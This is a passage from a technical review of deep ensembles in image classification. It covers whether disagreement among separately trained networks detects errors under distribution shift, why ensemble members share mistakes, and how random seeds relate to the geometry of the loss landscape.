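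The study also found that ensembling nearly always lowered confidence but did not always improve calibration. When single networks were already well calibrated, averaging their predictions tended to produce an underconfident ensemble. Some of the ensembles' advantage under shift may therefore arise simply because averaging lowers confidence and networks are usually overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

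### What disagreement adds to a single network's doubt

If shift also makes each network less confident on its own, a rise in disagreement might add little to what a single network already provides. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this. The paper defined a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for a 50–50 one. With this measure, as with entropy, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the labels.

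The researchers trained ten five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with each ensemble using a different architecture. Some of the shifted test sets contained new images that other researchers had collected using the original procedures. Another, CINIC-10, had the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but took its images from ImageNet. The rest were artificially corrupted copies of the original test images.

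Ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted data, as earlier work had found. But they disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on shifted ones when the members were equally unsure individually. Across architectures and datasets, the remaining differences were a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose disagreement averages 0.02 on images that the members classify with high confidence and 0.30 on images that they classify with low confidence. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones are in the low-confidence group, average disagreement rises from 0.048 to 0.132 only because that group is larger under shift, while disagreement within each group stays the same.

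Disagreement among ensemble members, measured as variance, equals the Jensen gap for squared error, which is the improvement from averaging their predictions. Abe and colleagues combined four small networks and compared the improvement on each CIFAR-10 image with the improvement from using one wider network instead. The two correlated at 0.81, and at about 0.77 on one of the shifted sets, roughly as strongly as the improvements from two equally good ensembles. High disagreement thus marked images on which a bigger network would also have done better.

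Their last test relied on other researchers' finding that, across many image classifiers, accuracy on a shifted dataset falls close to a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data. Ensembles lay on the same line as single networks, whereas they would have lain above it if diversity made them especially robust. The coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles of four different architectures did not rise above the line either. So an ensemble does better under shift than one of its members, but no better than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data.

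The researchers conclude that it is dangerous to treat ensemble diversity as a reliable baseline for uncertainty. In their example, exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, did give more variance on shifted data at the same level of noise. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve performance, and they note that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult.

How strongly this result counts against disagreement as a warning depends on the comparison. Holding the members' uncertainty fixed removes much of the shift's effect, because the shift is what made them uncertain. Systems in use don't hold it fixed, so one that refers inputs for help when disagreement passes a threshold will still do so more often on shifted data, as the invented example shows. The result does challenge the idea that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs on which each network is confident,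 which are the inputs where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Most of the shifts were also mild. The fresh collections and CINIC-10 contain ordinary photographs of the same classes, and none of the test sets added new classes. The stronger distortions in the study by Zamyatin and colleagues followed the same pattern on average. Their ensemble's disagreement rose nearly fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.176, and the entropy of a single network rose 4.5-fold, from 0.073 to 0.327. The error rate rose about ninefold. These dataset averages don't show whether disagreement and entropy are high on the same images.

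*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) compared a single network that outlines brain tumours on scans with an ensemble of three seeds. When the researchers artificially corrupted the scans, disagreement within the ensemble rose, but the single network's confidence did not change. Disagreement therefore provided extra information, which Abe and colleagues did not find in image classifiers. This suggests that their result may not hold for every task, but the evidence is thin because the comparison used a single split of the data and the disagreement remained small in absolute terms.

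*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives a more favourable account of what seeds measure. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the randomness of training and a part due to which examples happened to be in the data. In its experiments, the training part, which deep ensembles capture, was usually larger. However, its theory assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities, and it does not cover mistakes that the training recipe imposes on every network.

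The calibration results show that under shift, networks are right less often at the same level of confidence. If disagreement at that level is no higher than before, as the finding of Abe and colleagues suggests, then a shifted image can have the same confidence and disagreement as a familiar one and still be more likely to be misclassified, so neither measure would reveal the extra errors. This is an inference from separate experiments, but it agrees with the ObjectNet figures, where disagreement rose a great deal and wrong agreement also rose.

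### When disagreement estimates the error rate

Even if disagreement misses many individual errors, it could still show how many there are. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the share of test inputs on which two training runs disagree is often close to the error rate of one run. Computing disagreement requires no correct answers, so researchers could use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

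The rate at which two networks disagree need not match their error rate. Two networks with error rate e could disagree on none of the inputs, if their errors were identical, or on up to a share of 2e, if they never erred on the same input. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different initial weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and an average disagreement rate of 30.7%. When only the order of the data differed, the rates were 33.5% and 30.2%. The two rates were somewhat closer when the networks had trained on separate halves of the data.

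Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks trained with the same recipe disagree equals their test error, on average, if the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Among all inputs on which 80% of such networks choose a given label, that label must be right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

- Two random networks disagree on such an input with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
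- By calibration, A is right on a share q of these inputs, and there a network errs with probability 1 − q. On the rest B is right, and a network errs with probability q. The error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement.

Since this is true for every q, it is true for all the inputs together. The proof does not depend on how the networks were trained or where the data came from, as long as the calibration condition holds on the test data.

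Disagreement between two networks gives a good estimate of their error rate only when their errors are correlated to the right degree. With two labels, disagreement equals the error rate only if the second network is wrong on exactly half of the inputs that the first gets wrong. At an error rate of 10%, independent networks would share a tenth of their errors and disagree on 18% of inputs, nearly twice the error rate.

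Calibration fails, however, when every network from the recipe agrees on a wrong answer, because it requires any label they all choose to be right every time. Disagreement then underestimates the error. On ObjectNet, the disagreement between two of D'Amour's ResNet-50 copies was 51%, but the error rate was 74%. Disagreement was too low even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 16% compared with an error rate of 24%. Jiang and colleagues suggested that calibration can perhaps be taken for granted on data like the training data, but these figures do not support that for ImageNet.

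Their own tests under shift gave mixed results. They trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement approximately matched the error rate in all but three combinations. One of the exceptions was training on photographs and testing on sketches. Finding out in advance whether a new combination is an exception would require labelled data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

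*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) repeated the experiments and found that an ensemble's calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Disagreement and error can also match in total but differ on individual inputs. Earlier experiments had found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less, and these differences happened to cancel. An accurate estimate for the whole dataset therefore doesn't identify the inputs that a person should check.

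*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way around the calibration problem that works for some shifts. It starts from the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, which Abe and colleagues also used. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way, using at least 150 networks for most of the shifts. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Computing agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its known accuracy on familiar data.

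For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy for a network that reaches 95% on clear images, and the actual accuracy line gives 87.4%. Both lines are straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On datasets where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. Unlike the direct comparison of disagreement with error, this method does not require the two to be equal. A consistent amount of shared error shifts the agreement of all the pairs, but the estimate remains accurate if the two lines still coincide.

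The pattern failed on two of the eight shifts in the main experiments. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, a straight line explained 74% of the variation in accuracy and 42% of the variation in agreement. For images of cancer tissue it explained only 26% and 23%. The failure shows up in the unlabelled data as a wide scatter in the points for agreement, which Baek and colleagues propose using as a warning. The warning is based on a regularity across benchmarks rather than a theorem, and they found that the slopes do not match for other kinds of classifier.

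Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the loss of accuracy on cancer tissue came from batch normalization, a common component that rescales signals inside a network using statistics from the data. If they are right, one shared component caused much of the loss in networks that otherwise differed in their seeds and architectures.

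## Why separately trained networks learn the same mistakes

The members of a deep ensemble share their training data, architecture and training procedure, and any of these can lead all of them to the same wrong answer. Several of these causes often act together, but a developer can usually tell them apart by changing one at a time and checking whether the shared mistake goes away.

### Faults in the shared data

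Suppose a developer trains five networks to distinguish cows from camels using 1,000 photographs, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background would both classify all 1,000 correctly, so the data don't favour either one. But the background rule would mistake a cow on a beach for a camel, while the shape rule would classify it correctly.

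The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the term by separating core features, whose relation to the label is the same in training and in use, from spurious features, whose relation to the label changes. The cow's shape is a core feature, and the grass background is a spurious one.

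But the data don't force all five networks to rely on the background. If three used the background and two used the shape, they would disagree about the cow on the beach, and the system would ask for help. Similarly, if no training photograph shows a camel lying down, the loss doesn't constrain the networks' answers for such camels, so their answers could differ. Systematically wrong labels are worse because learning the mistake lowers the loss. If the people who labelled the photographs mistook every young camel for a cow, any network that fits the data well learns to do the same.

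A developer can test for wrong labels by correcting them and retraining. Adding cows on sand and camels on grass would probably fix the background problem, but it wouldn't explain why all five networks had used the background. A better test is to crop the background out of the original photographs. If the networks then learn to recognise the shape, the photographs already contained enough information, and the networks hadn't used it because the background was easier to learn.

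### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Their simplest feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. Their more complex features, called slabs, need more because the two classes alternate along the feature's range of values.

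After training, the researchers shuffled features among the test examples to break their relation to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and each predicted the label perfectly. When they removed the simple feature from the training data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

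The result was the same for images made by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four different architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In the tests with slabs, changing the optimizer or making the initial weights ten times larger or smaller made no difference.

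A simplified dataset shows why this happens. On the simple feature, one class is at +1 and the other at −1. On the slab feature, the first class is at both −1 and +1, and the other is at 0. Early in training, nearly every example pushes the weight on the simple feature in a useful direction. On the slab feature, the examples at −1 and +1 push in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weight on the slab feature hardly moves from its initial value, while the weight on the simple feature becomes much larger. The probability of this result approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, so almost every random seed produces it.

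LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input matches the label in almost every example. The network learns the shortcut first. It then classifies most examples so confidently that they barely change the weights, and it does not learn the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. The difficulty function, the probability that a network from the recipe is wrong, is therefore close to 1 on every exception, and because there are only two labels, all the members give the same wrong answer.

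The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network can eventually learn the true rule, although it also keeps the shortcut.

The most direct evidence about ensembles is a comparison in the appendix of Shah and colleagues' paper, where different seeds led networks to different features only when no single feature was the simplest. They trained networks on two datasets, and a single network was right about 75% of the time on each. One dataset contained only slabs of equal complexity. Networks with different seeds relied on different slabs, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%, respectively. The other dataset contained perfectly predictive slabs and a simpler feature that allowed at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on the simpler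 feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%.

Real data may rarely contain features as neatly separated as these. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers had demonstrated the extreme form of the bias on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

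The extent to which separately trained networks share mistakes can depend heavily on their architecture. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) altered images of handwritten digits so that ten pixels perfectly indicated the label during training, then tested the networks without this cue. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every pixel, were right 88.70% of the time individually and 88.73% as an ensemble of ten, so ensembling barely helped. For small convolutional networks, ensembling raised accuracy from 48.63% to 72.99%. Removing the cue harmed these networks more, but a large part of the harm varied with the random seed.

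*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models outperformed larger single models on unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues, however, found no such advantage for image classifiers.

Shah and colleagues suggest that real images contain several easy but unreliable cues, such as colour and texture, and that ensembles improve by combining these cues instead of learning a harder one, such as shape. If so, the members would make different mistakes when one easy cue fails, but the same mistake when only shape gives the right answer. That would fit the overlapping errors that Geirhos and colleagues found on photographs with misleading textures.

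Researchers disagree about the cause. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work that attributes shortcuts to the usual classification loss, which favours a boundary with the largest possible margin, or distance from the nearest examples. A network then gives weight to a spurious feature even when a core feature is more reliable, because using both increases the margin. This can't explain the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks did not learn a rule combining all the features even though it would have had a larger margin. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that simplicity bias can hurt performance on groups that are harder to learn, even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut.

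### Adversarial examples that transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. It transfers if it also makes other networks fail. Transfer is the worst case for an ensemble because an attacker can look for a shared mistake instead of waiting for one to occur.

Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest feature, is one explanation for why an attack that fools one network can also fool others. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network when added to any input. Between 99.3% and 99.9% of that change fell on the simplest feature. On the slab datasets, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were all vulnerable to essentially the same change, because the same feature was simplest for each. The change can also be small, because its size is fixed when a network relies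 on a single feature, whereas it would have to grow in proportion to √d if the network combined all d features.

Keeping the seeds secret would then offer little protection. An attacker who knows the training procedure, or perhaps only the kind of data, could train a separate network and design the attack against it. Adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy under attack from nearly 0% to at least 98% on the images that combined digits and photographs, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

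### A common extrapolation in very wide networks

Members may also agree because they extrapolate in the same way from correct and varied data. The mathematics is clearest for extremely wide networks, in which training changes each weight so little that the output is nearly linear in those changes. In this limit, a fixed function Θ, the neural tangent kernel, determines how much a training step that changes the output at one input also changes the output at another. Θ depends on the architecture but not on the seed.

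Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the random function that a network computes before training. After full training with squared error, as He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) explain in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + A(x)[Y − f₀(X)], where A(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

A(x) is a row of numbers, one for each training example, and it is the same for every seed. Since f₀ averages to zero over seeds,

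average over seeds = A(x)Y

variance over seeds = K(x, x) + A(x)K(X, X)A(x)ᵀ − 2A(x)K(X, x)

where K is the covariance of the untrained outputs. The labels Y determine the average but do not appear in the variance. The disagreement at a new input would therefore be exactly the same if the training labels had been different. If the labels lead to a badly wrong extrapolation, the spread between members does not reflect it.

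Fitting a straight line, f(x) = b + wx, to a single example at x = 1 with label y illustrates this. Let the initial values b₀ and w₀ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent changes b and w by equal amounts until b + w = y. At x = 3 the trained line then gives

f(3) = 2y + w₀ − b₀

The average over seeds is 2y, and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. If the true answer is y everywhere, the average is wrong by y, so the error is 1 for a label of 1 and 100 for a label of 100. The standard deviation is about 1.4 in both cases.

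In this model, disagreement increases with distance from the example, so it measures unfamiliarity but not how wrong the common answer is. Exact Bayesian inference with the same kernel has the same limitation, because its variance doesn't depend on the labels either.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels differ from seed to seed. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) showed that these differences add terms to the predictive variance, including one that depends on the labels. Experiments with ensembles of 100 linearized networks confirmed that the added terms shrink in proportion to 1/width. The result is weak evidence about networks that learn new features during training, because the linearized model cannot learn them.

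A developer can test how closely a real ensemble follows this account by retraining it on the same inputs with different labels. If the spread of its predictions at new inputs stays about the same, the spread reflects where the training inputs lie rather than what the networks learned about them. Even if the spread changes with the labels, it contains no information about the true answers at new inputs beyond what the training labels imply.

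### What disagreement measures in overparameterized networks

Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough adjustable weights to fit every training example exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, asked what the variance between such models measures. They studied random-feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer is trained. Under mild assumptions, they proved that an infinitely large ensemble of these models gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, f∞. It follows that

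variance between members = average of [f(x) − f∞(x)]²

The variance is the typical squared amount by which a prediction would change if the model were made infinitely wide. It is small when the wider model would make the same mistake. This gives a theoretical basis for Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement is highest on images where a bigger network would also have done better.

The labels affect the variance here, unlike in the linearized model above. The linearized networks start from random functions, whereas Dern and colleagues' models start from zero and differ only in their random features. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the labels multiply the variance at every input by the same factor, so they don't change which inputs appear most uncertain. Apart from that factor, the ensemble variance equals the usual Bayesian variance. This is no longer true with more realistic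 features. In a test with six training points and 200 features, the ensemble and Bayesian variances differed substantially across the range of inputs.

Widening the models also makes them more alike, because their variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features, while the error of their infinite-width limit, f∞, remains. High agreement among very wide models may therefore reflect only their width.

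It isn't clear how far this applies to networks in which every layer learns. Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of ordinary networks predicted Californian house prices about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights. But Wang and Wang (*Agree to Disagree*, 2025) argue from experiments with 3,000 image classifiers that ensembling and widening work by different mechanisms, even though their benefits are correlated.

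### Softmax saturation

Sometimes members differ a great deal internally but report nearly identical probabilities. A classifier first computes a score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two labels, the probability of the first depends only on the gap between the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

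Suppose three members give "camel" a higher logit than "cow", by 5, 10 and 20. Their probabilities for "camel" are 99.3%, 99.995% and almost exactly 100%. The largest logit gap is four times the smallest, but the disagreement is only about 0.003 bits, compared with 1 bit for two members that each assign 100% to a different label.

Far from the training data, the gap between a network's two highest scores is often large. Many networks are piecewise linear, so far enough along any straight line each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two highest scores change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the probability of the top label approaches 1. If every member of the ensemble gives the same label the highest score, their probabilities for it all saturate near 1, even if the gaps grow at very different rates. If members give different labels the highest score,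 they disagree strongly.

Saturation removes a sign that the answer might be doubtful but, unlike the other causes, doesn't make the answer wrong. A developer can detect it without retraining by comparing the spread of the gaps with the spread of the probabilities. If only the gaps spread out on unfamiliar inputs, the members differ in a way that doesn't show after the softmax. The spread of the gaps is an imperfect warning, though, because it is also large on some easy inputs where every member is rightly certain.

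### Directions absent from training

In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the pixels near the edge are black in every image, so their values are always zero. Each member of the ensemble multiplies these values by weights in its first layer, so those weights have no effect on the training loss. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, shrinks them towards zero. After training, changing those pixels from black to white doesn't change any member's answer.

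Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same happens for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as a fixed sum of several pixels. A Bayesian neural network instead samples these weights from its prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, because the data provide no information about them. A change in the edge pixels therefore affects each sample differently.

That variety is harmful if the change is only noise. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and a single ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 points more accurate on clean images. Adding noise only in directions where the training data hardly varied hurt the Bayesian network but barely affected the ordinary one. Izmailov and colleagues improved the Bayesian network's accuracy with a prior that keeps the weights small in those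 directions, which in effect makes it behave more like an ordinarily trained network.

Ignoring features that never varied in training can protect accuracy against noise, but it can also suppress a useful warning. If every scan in a hospital's training data has a black border and a faulty scanner later prints an error code there, an ensemble may give the same diagnosis as it would without the code. To test for this, a developer can alter inputs only in directions that were constant in training. If no member's output changes, the ensemble's outputs cannot be used to detect anything that appears in those directions.

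Regularization is only part of the explanation. Without it, the unused weights keep their initial values, which are usually small enough for the network to remain robust. When Izmailov and colleagues trained fully connected networks without regularization, larger initial weights reduced accuracy on most kinds of corrupted image.

### What more seeds can remove

Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that varies with the seed. For squared error, the expected loss of an ensemble of M members is therefore

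L(M) = S + V/M

where V is that part for a single network and S is what remains in an infinitely large ensemble, including noise in the labels. Wang and Wang point out that two networks are enough to estimate this limit. Since L(1) = S + V and L(2) = S + V/2, it follows that S = 2L(2) − L(1). If single networks have an average loss of 0.30 and pairs 0.26, the limit is 0.22. Five members already reach 0.236, so training hundreds more would gain at most 0.016. The estimate requires labelled examples of the kind that the system will meet in use.

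More seeds can remove errors that arise because each network happened to rely on a different one of several equally easy features. They also average out the random starting functions in the linearized model. Tangsali and colleagues note that the number of members affects how stable the estimated variance is, so more seeds give a steadier estimate of the spread but don't change the spread itself.

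Training more members from different seeds cannot correct wrong labels that every member has learned, or stop members from relying on the same easiest feature. It also does not change their common extrapolation A(x)Y or make them respond to directions that training has left unused. If the softmax hides differences between members, adding more saturated members reveals little, but the existing members' pre-softmax scores may show the differences without further training.

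## Random initialization and the loss landscape

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. The usual explanation for why this is enough to make them disagree is that different starting weights lead training to different low points of the loss, and networks at different low points compute different functions. Experiments support much of this explanation, but networks that compute different functions can still make the same mistakes.

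### Basins, barriers and modes

A network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions. The loss landscape gives the training loss at every point, as a relief map gives the height of every place, and training moves the network downhill from a random start. To find out whether two trained networks with weights A and B lie in the same valley, researchers test the networks on the straight line between them, (1 − λ)A + λB, for values of λ from 0 to 1. The loss barrier measures how far the loss rises on the way:

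barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of A and B

If the barrier between two networks is about zero, they have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a region whose trained solutions are connected in this way. Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, regardless of which weights produce it. Other papers often use it to mean a low point in the loss landscape, so readers can easily assume that a new location in the landscape means a new function.

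A very small network shows why that assumption fails. Suppose it has one input and two hidden units and computes

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the output is |x|. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and the output is still |x|. Halfway between these two settings both weights are 0, so the output is 0 everywhere. If the training data are y = 1 at x = 1 and at x = −1, the squared error is 0 at both settings and 1 at the midpoint, so there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them even though they compute the same function.

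Large networks have a great deal of permutation symmetry, meaning that their units can be reordered without changing the output. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of such reorderings for a ResNet-50 at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Two ensemble members can therefore be far apart in weight space, with a high loss barrier between them, and still make identical predictions. Testing whether different seeds produce diversity requires comparing the members' predictions.

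### Different seeds compared with samples from one run

Fort and colleagues made that comparison. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10: two convolutional networks that were right on 64% and 71% of test images, and a 20-layer ResNet that was right on 90%. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and on ImageNet. They compared different seeds with cheaper ways to get several networks out of a single training run:

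- Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the researchers saved at different times during the run.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of units in the trained network.
- Random directions are steps away from the trained weights along a randomly chosen line.
- Gaussian sampling fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights from the last part of training and draws new weights from it. The diagonal version treats every weight separately, while the low-rank version keeps the main ways in which the weights varied together.

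Checkpoints from one run had similar weights and gave similar predictions. Networks from different seeds had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, but this is weak evidence because two random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly always at right angles. However, their predictions also differed much more than those of the checkpoints. In a two-dimensional projection of the predictions, the samples from each run clustered around that run and did not overlap with those from other runs.

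Fort and colleagues plotted each sampled network's accuracy against its disagreement with a reference network. They divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate, because a bad network disagrees with a good one more just by being wrong more often. At a given accuracy, networks trained from different seeds disagreed more than those produced by any method of sampling around one solution. The gap was wider for harder problems and more powerful networks.

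They also calculated how much two networks would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated. Let the networks have accuracies a and b on a problem with C labels, and let wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong labels. Then

disagreement = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two networks disagree when one is right and the other wrong, or when both are wrong but choose different labels. If each is right 90% of the time on ten labels, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they disagree at a rate of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 8/9, or about 0.189. For two seeds of one recipe, this is also the highest possible average disagreement, and reaching it would require the difficulty function to be the same on every input.

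Independent runs fell short of this limit in all the experiments, sometimes by a wide margin. The ResNet-50 copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images, whereas uncorrelated copies with the same accuracy would have disagreed on about 42%.

The researchers then tested the networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN photographs of house numbers, which show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They took five networks from each source and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions.

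| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Networks trained from different seeds diverged 2.5 times as much as checkpoints and 11 times as much as samples from the diagonal Gaussian, which is strong evidence that seeds are the better source of disagreement. The disagreement was still modest in absolute terms, even though every possible answer was wrong. Five networks that were each certain of a different label would score at least 1.61.

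### Initial weights and data order

The initial weights contribute more to diversity than the data order does, but Fort and colleagues found that the data order's contribution was larger when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was high. On one type of processor, even runs with identical initial weights and data order did not end with exactly the same predictions.

Yet networks that start from the same weights can end in different basins. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained copies of a network from the same initial weights but with different data orders and augmentation. For every network except the smallest, the error on the straight line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. These copies ended in the same basin only if they also shared the beginning of training.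 Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed the first 20%.

Together, the two studies suggest that barriers are a poor measure of diversity. Changing only the data order usually raises the barrier to its practical maximum, where the network midway between the two trained networks performs at chance, but it changes the predictions less than new initial weights do.

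### Why samples around one solution add little

Bayesian methods try to average the predictions of all plausible settings of the weights. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that deep ensembles approximate this average well, although researchers often describe them as a competitor to Bayesian methods. If two settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the average, however plausible it is. Many Bayesian methods draw all their samples from one basin, so many of those samples compute nearly the same function.

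Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a regression problem small enough to compute the full average with a slow but nearly exact method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that average than a standard method confined to one basin. The single-basin method was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the full average, while adding samples from the single basin made hardly any difference. Both methods were compared with the ideal average for that kind of network, not with the true function.

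Sampling around a solution can still usefully supplement training from several random seeds. Wilson and Izmailov fitted a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks and drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. On strongly blurred CIFAR-10 images, this gave clearly better predicted probabilities than an ordinary ensemble with the same number of training runs. Fort and colleagues also found that the benefits of using different seeds and sampling locally are cumulative.

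Some methods try to visit several modes in one run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. Fort and colleagues tested one such method, cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC, using its inventors' code. It did well in absolute terms, but networks trained from separate seeds learned significantly more diverse functions on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### From separate basins to different mistakes

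The geometric case for seeds, spelled out in full, makes four claims:

1. Different seeds lead to different basins.
2. Networks in different basins compute different functions.
3. Networks that compute different functions make different mistakes.
4. Networks within one basin cannot be as diverse.

Different seeds appear to lead to different basins, judging by the test error along straight lines between the trained networks' weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Between two networks of an older design, VGG-16, the error reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For pairs of networks of two newer designs, it reached 80% and 66%.

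But the researchers avoided the barrier by replacing the straight line with two line segments that meet at a bend, and training the weights at the bend to keep the loss low along the whole path. One bend was enough to keep the error nearly constant. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths using a method from molecular physics. Along the paths between their deep networks, the test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the solutions are best seen as parts of one connected region of low loss rather than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

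Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes such paths possible. In the two-unit network above, no straight line can swap the units without passing through a bad network. The swap becomes possible with a third unit whose output weight is zero at first. The third unit becomes a copy of the second and takes over its contribution to the output. The second can then change into a copy of the first and take over from it, and the first can replace the third to complete the swap. The network's output is |x| throughout.

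Reordering a network's units may remove even the straight-line barriers. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that permutation symmetry accounts for nearly all of them. As *REPAIR* (2022) states the conjecture, almost every solution that ordinary training finds for a sufficiently wide network can have its units reordered so that no barrier separates it from the others. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods that match each unit in one network with a similar unit in another, and used them to be the first to join two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 by a straight line with no barrier. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

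Other results are less favourable to the conjecture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that a notable barrier remains between convolutional networks after reordering, and that training with a large learning rate seems to find solutions that really are diverse. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns two networks at a time. In an ensemble of five, each member would need a single ordering that connects it to all the others.

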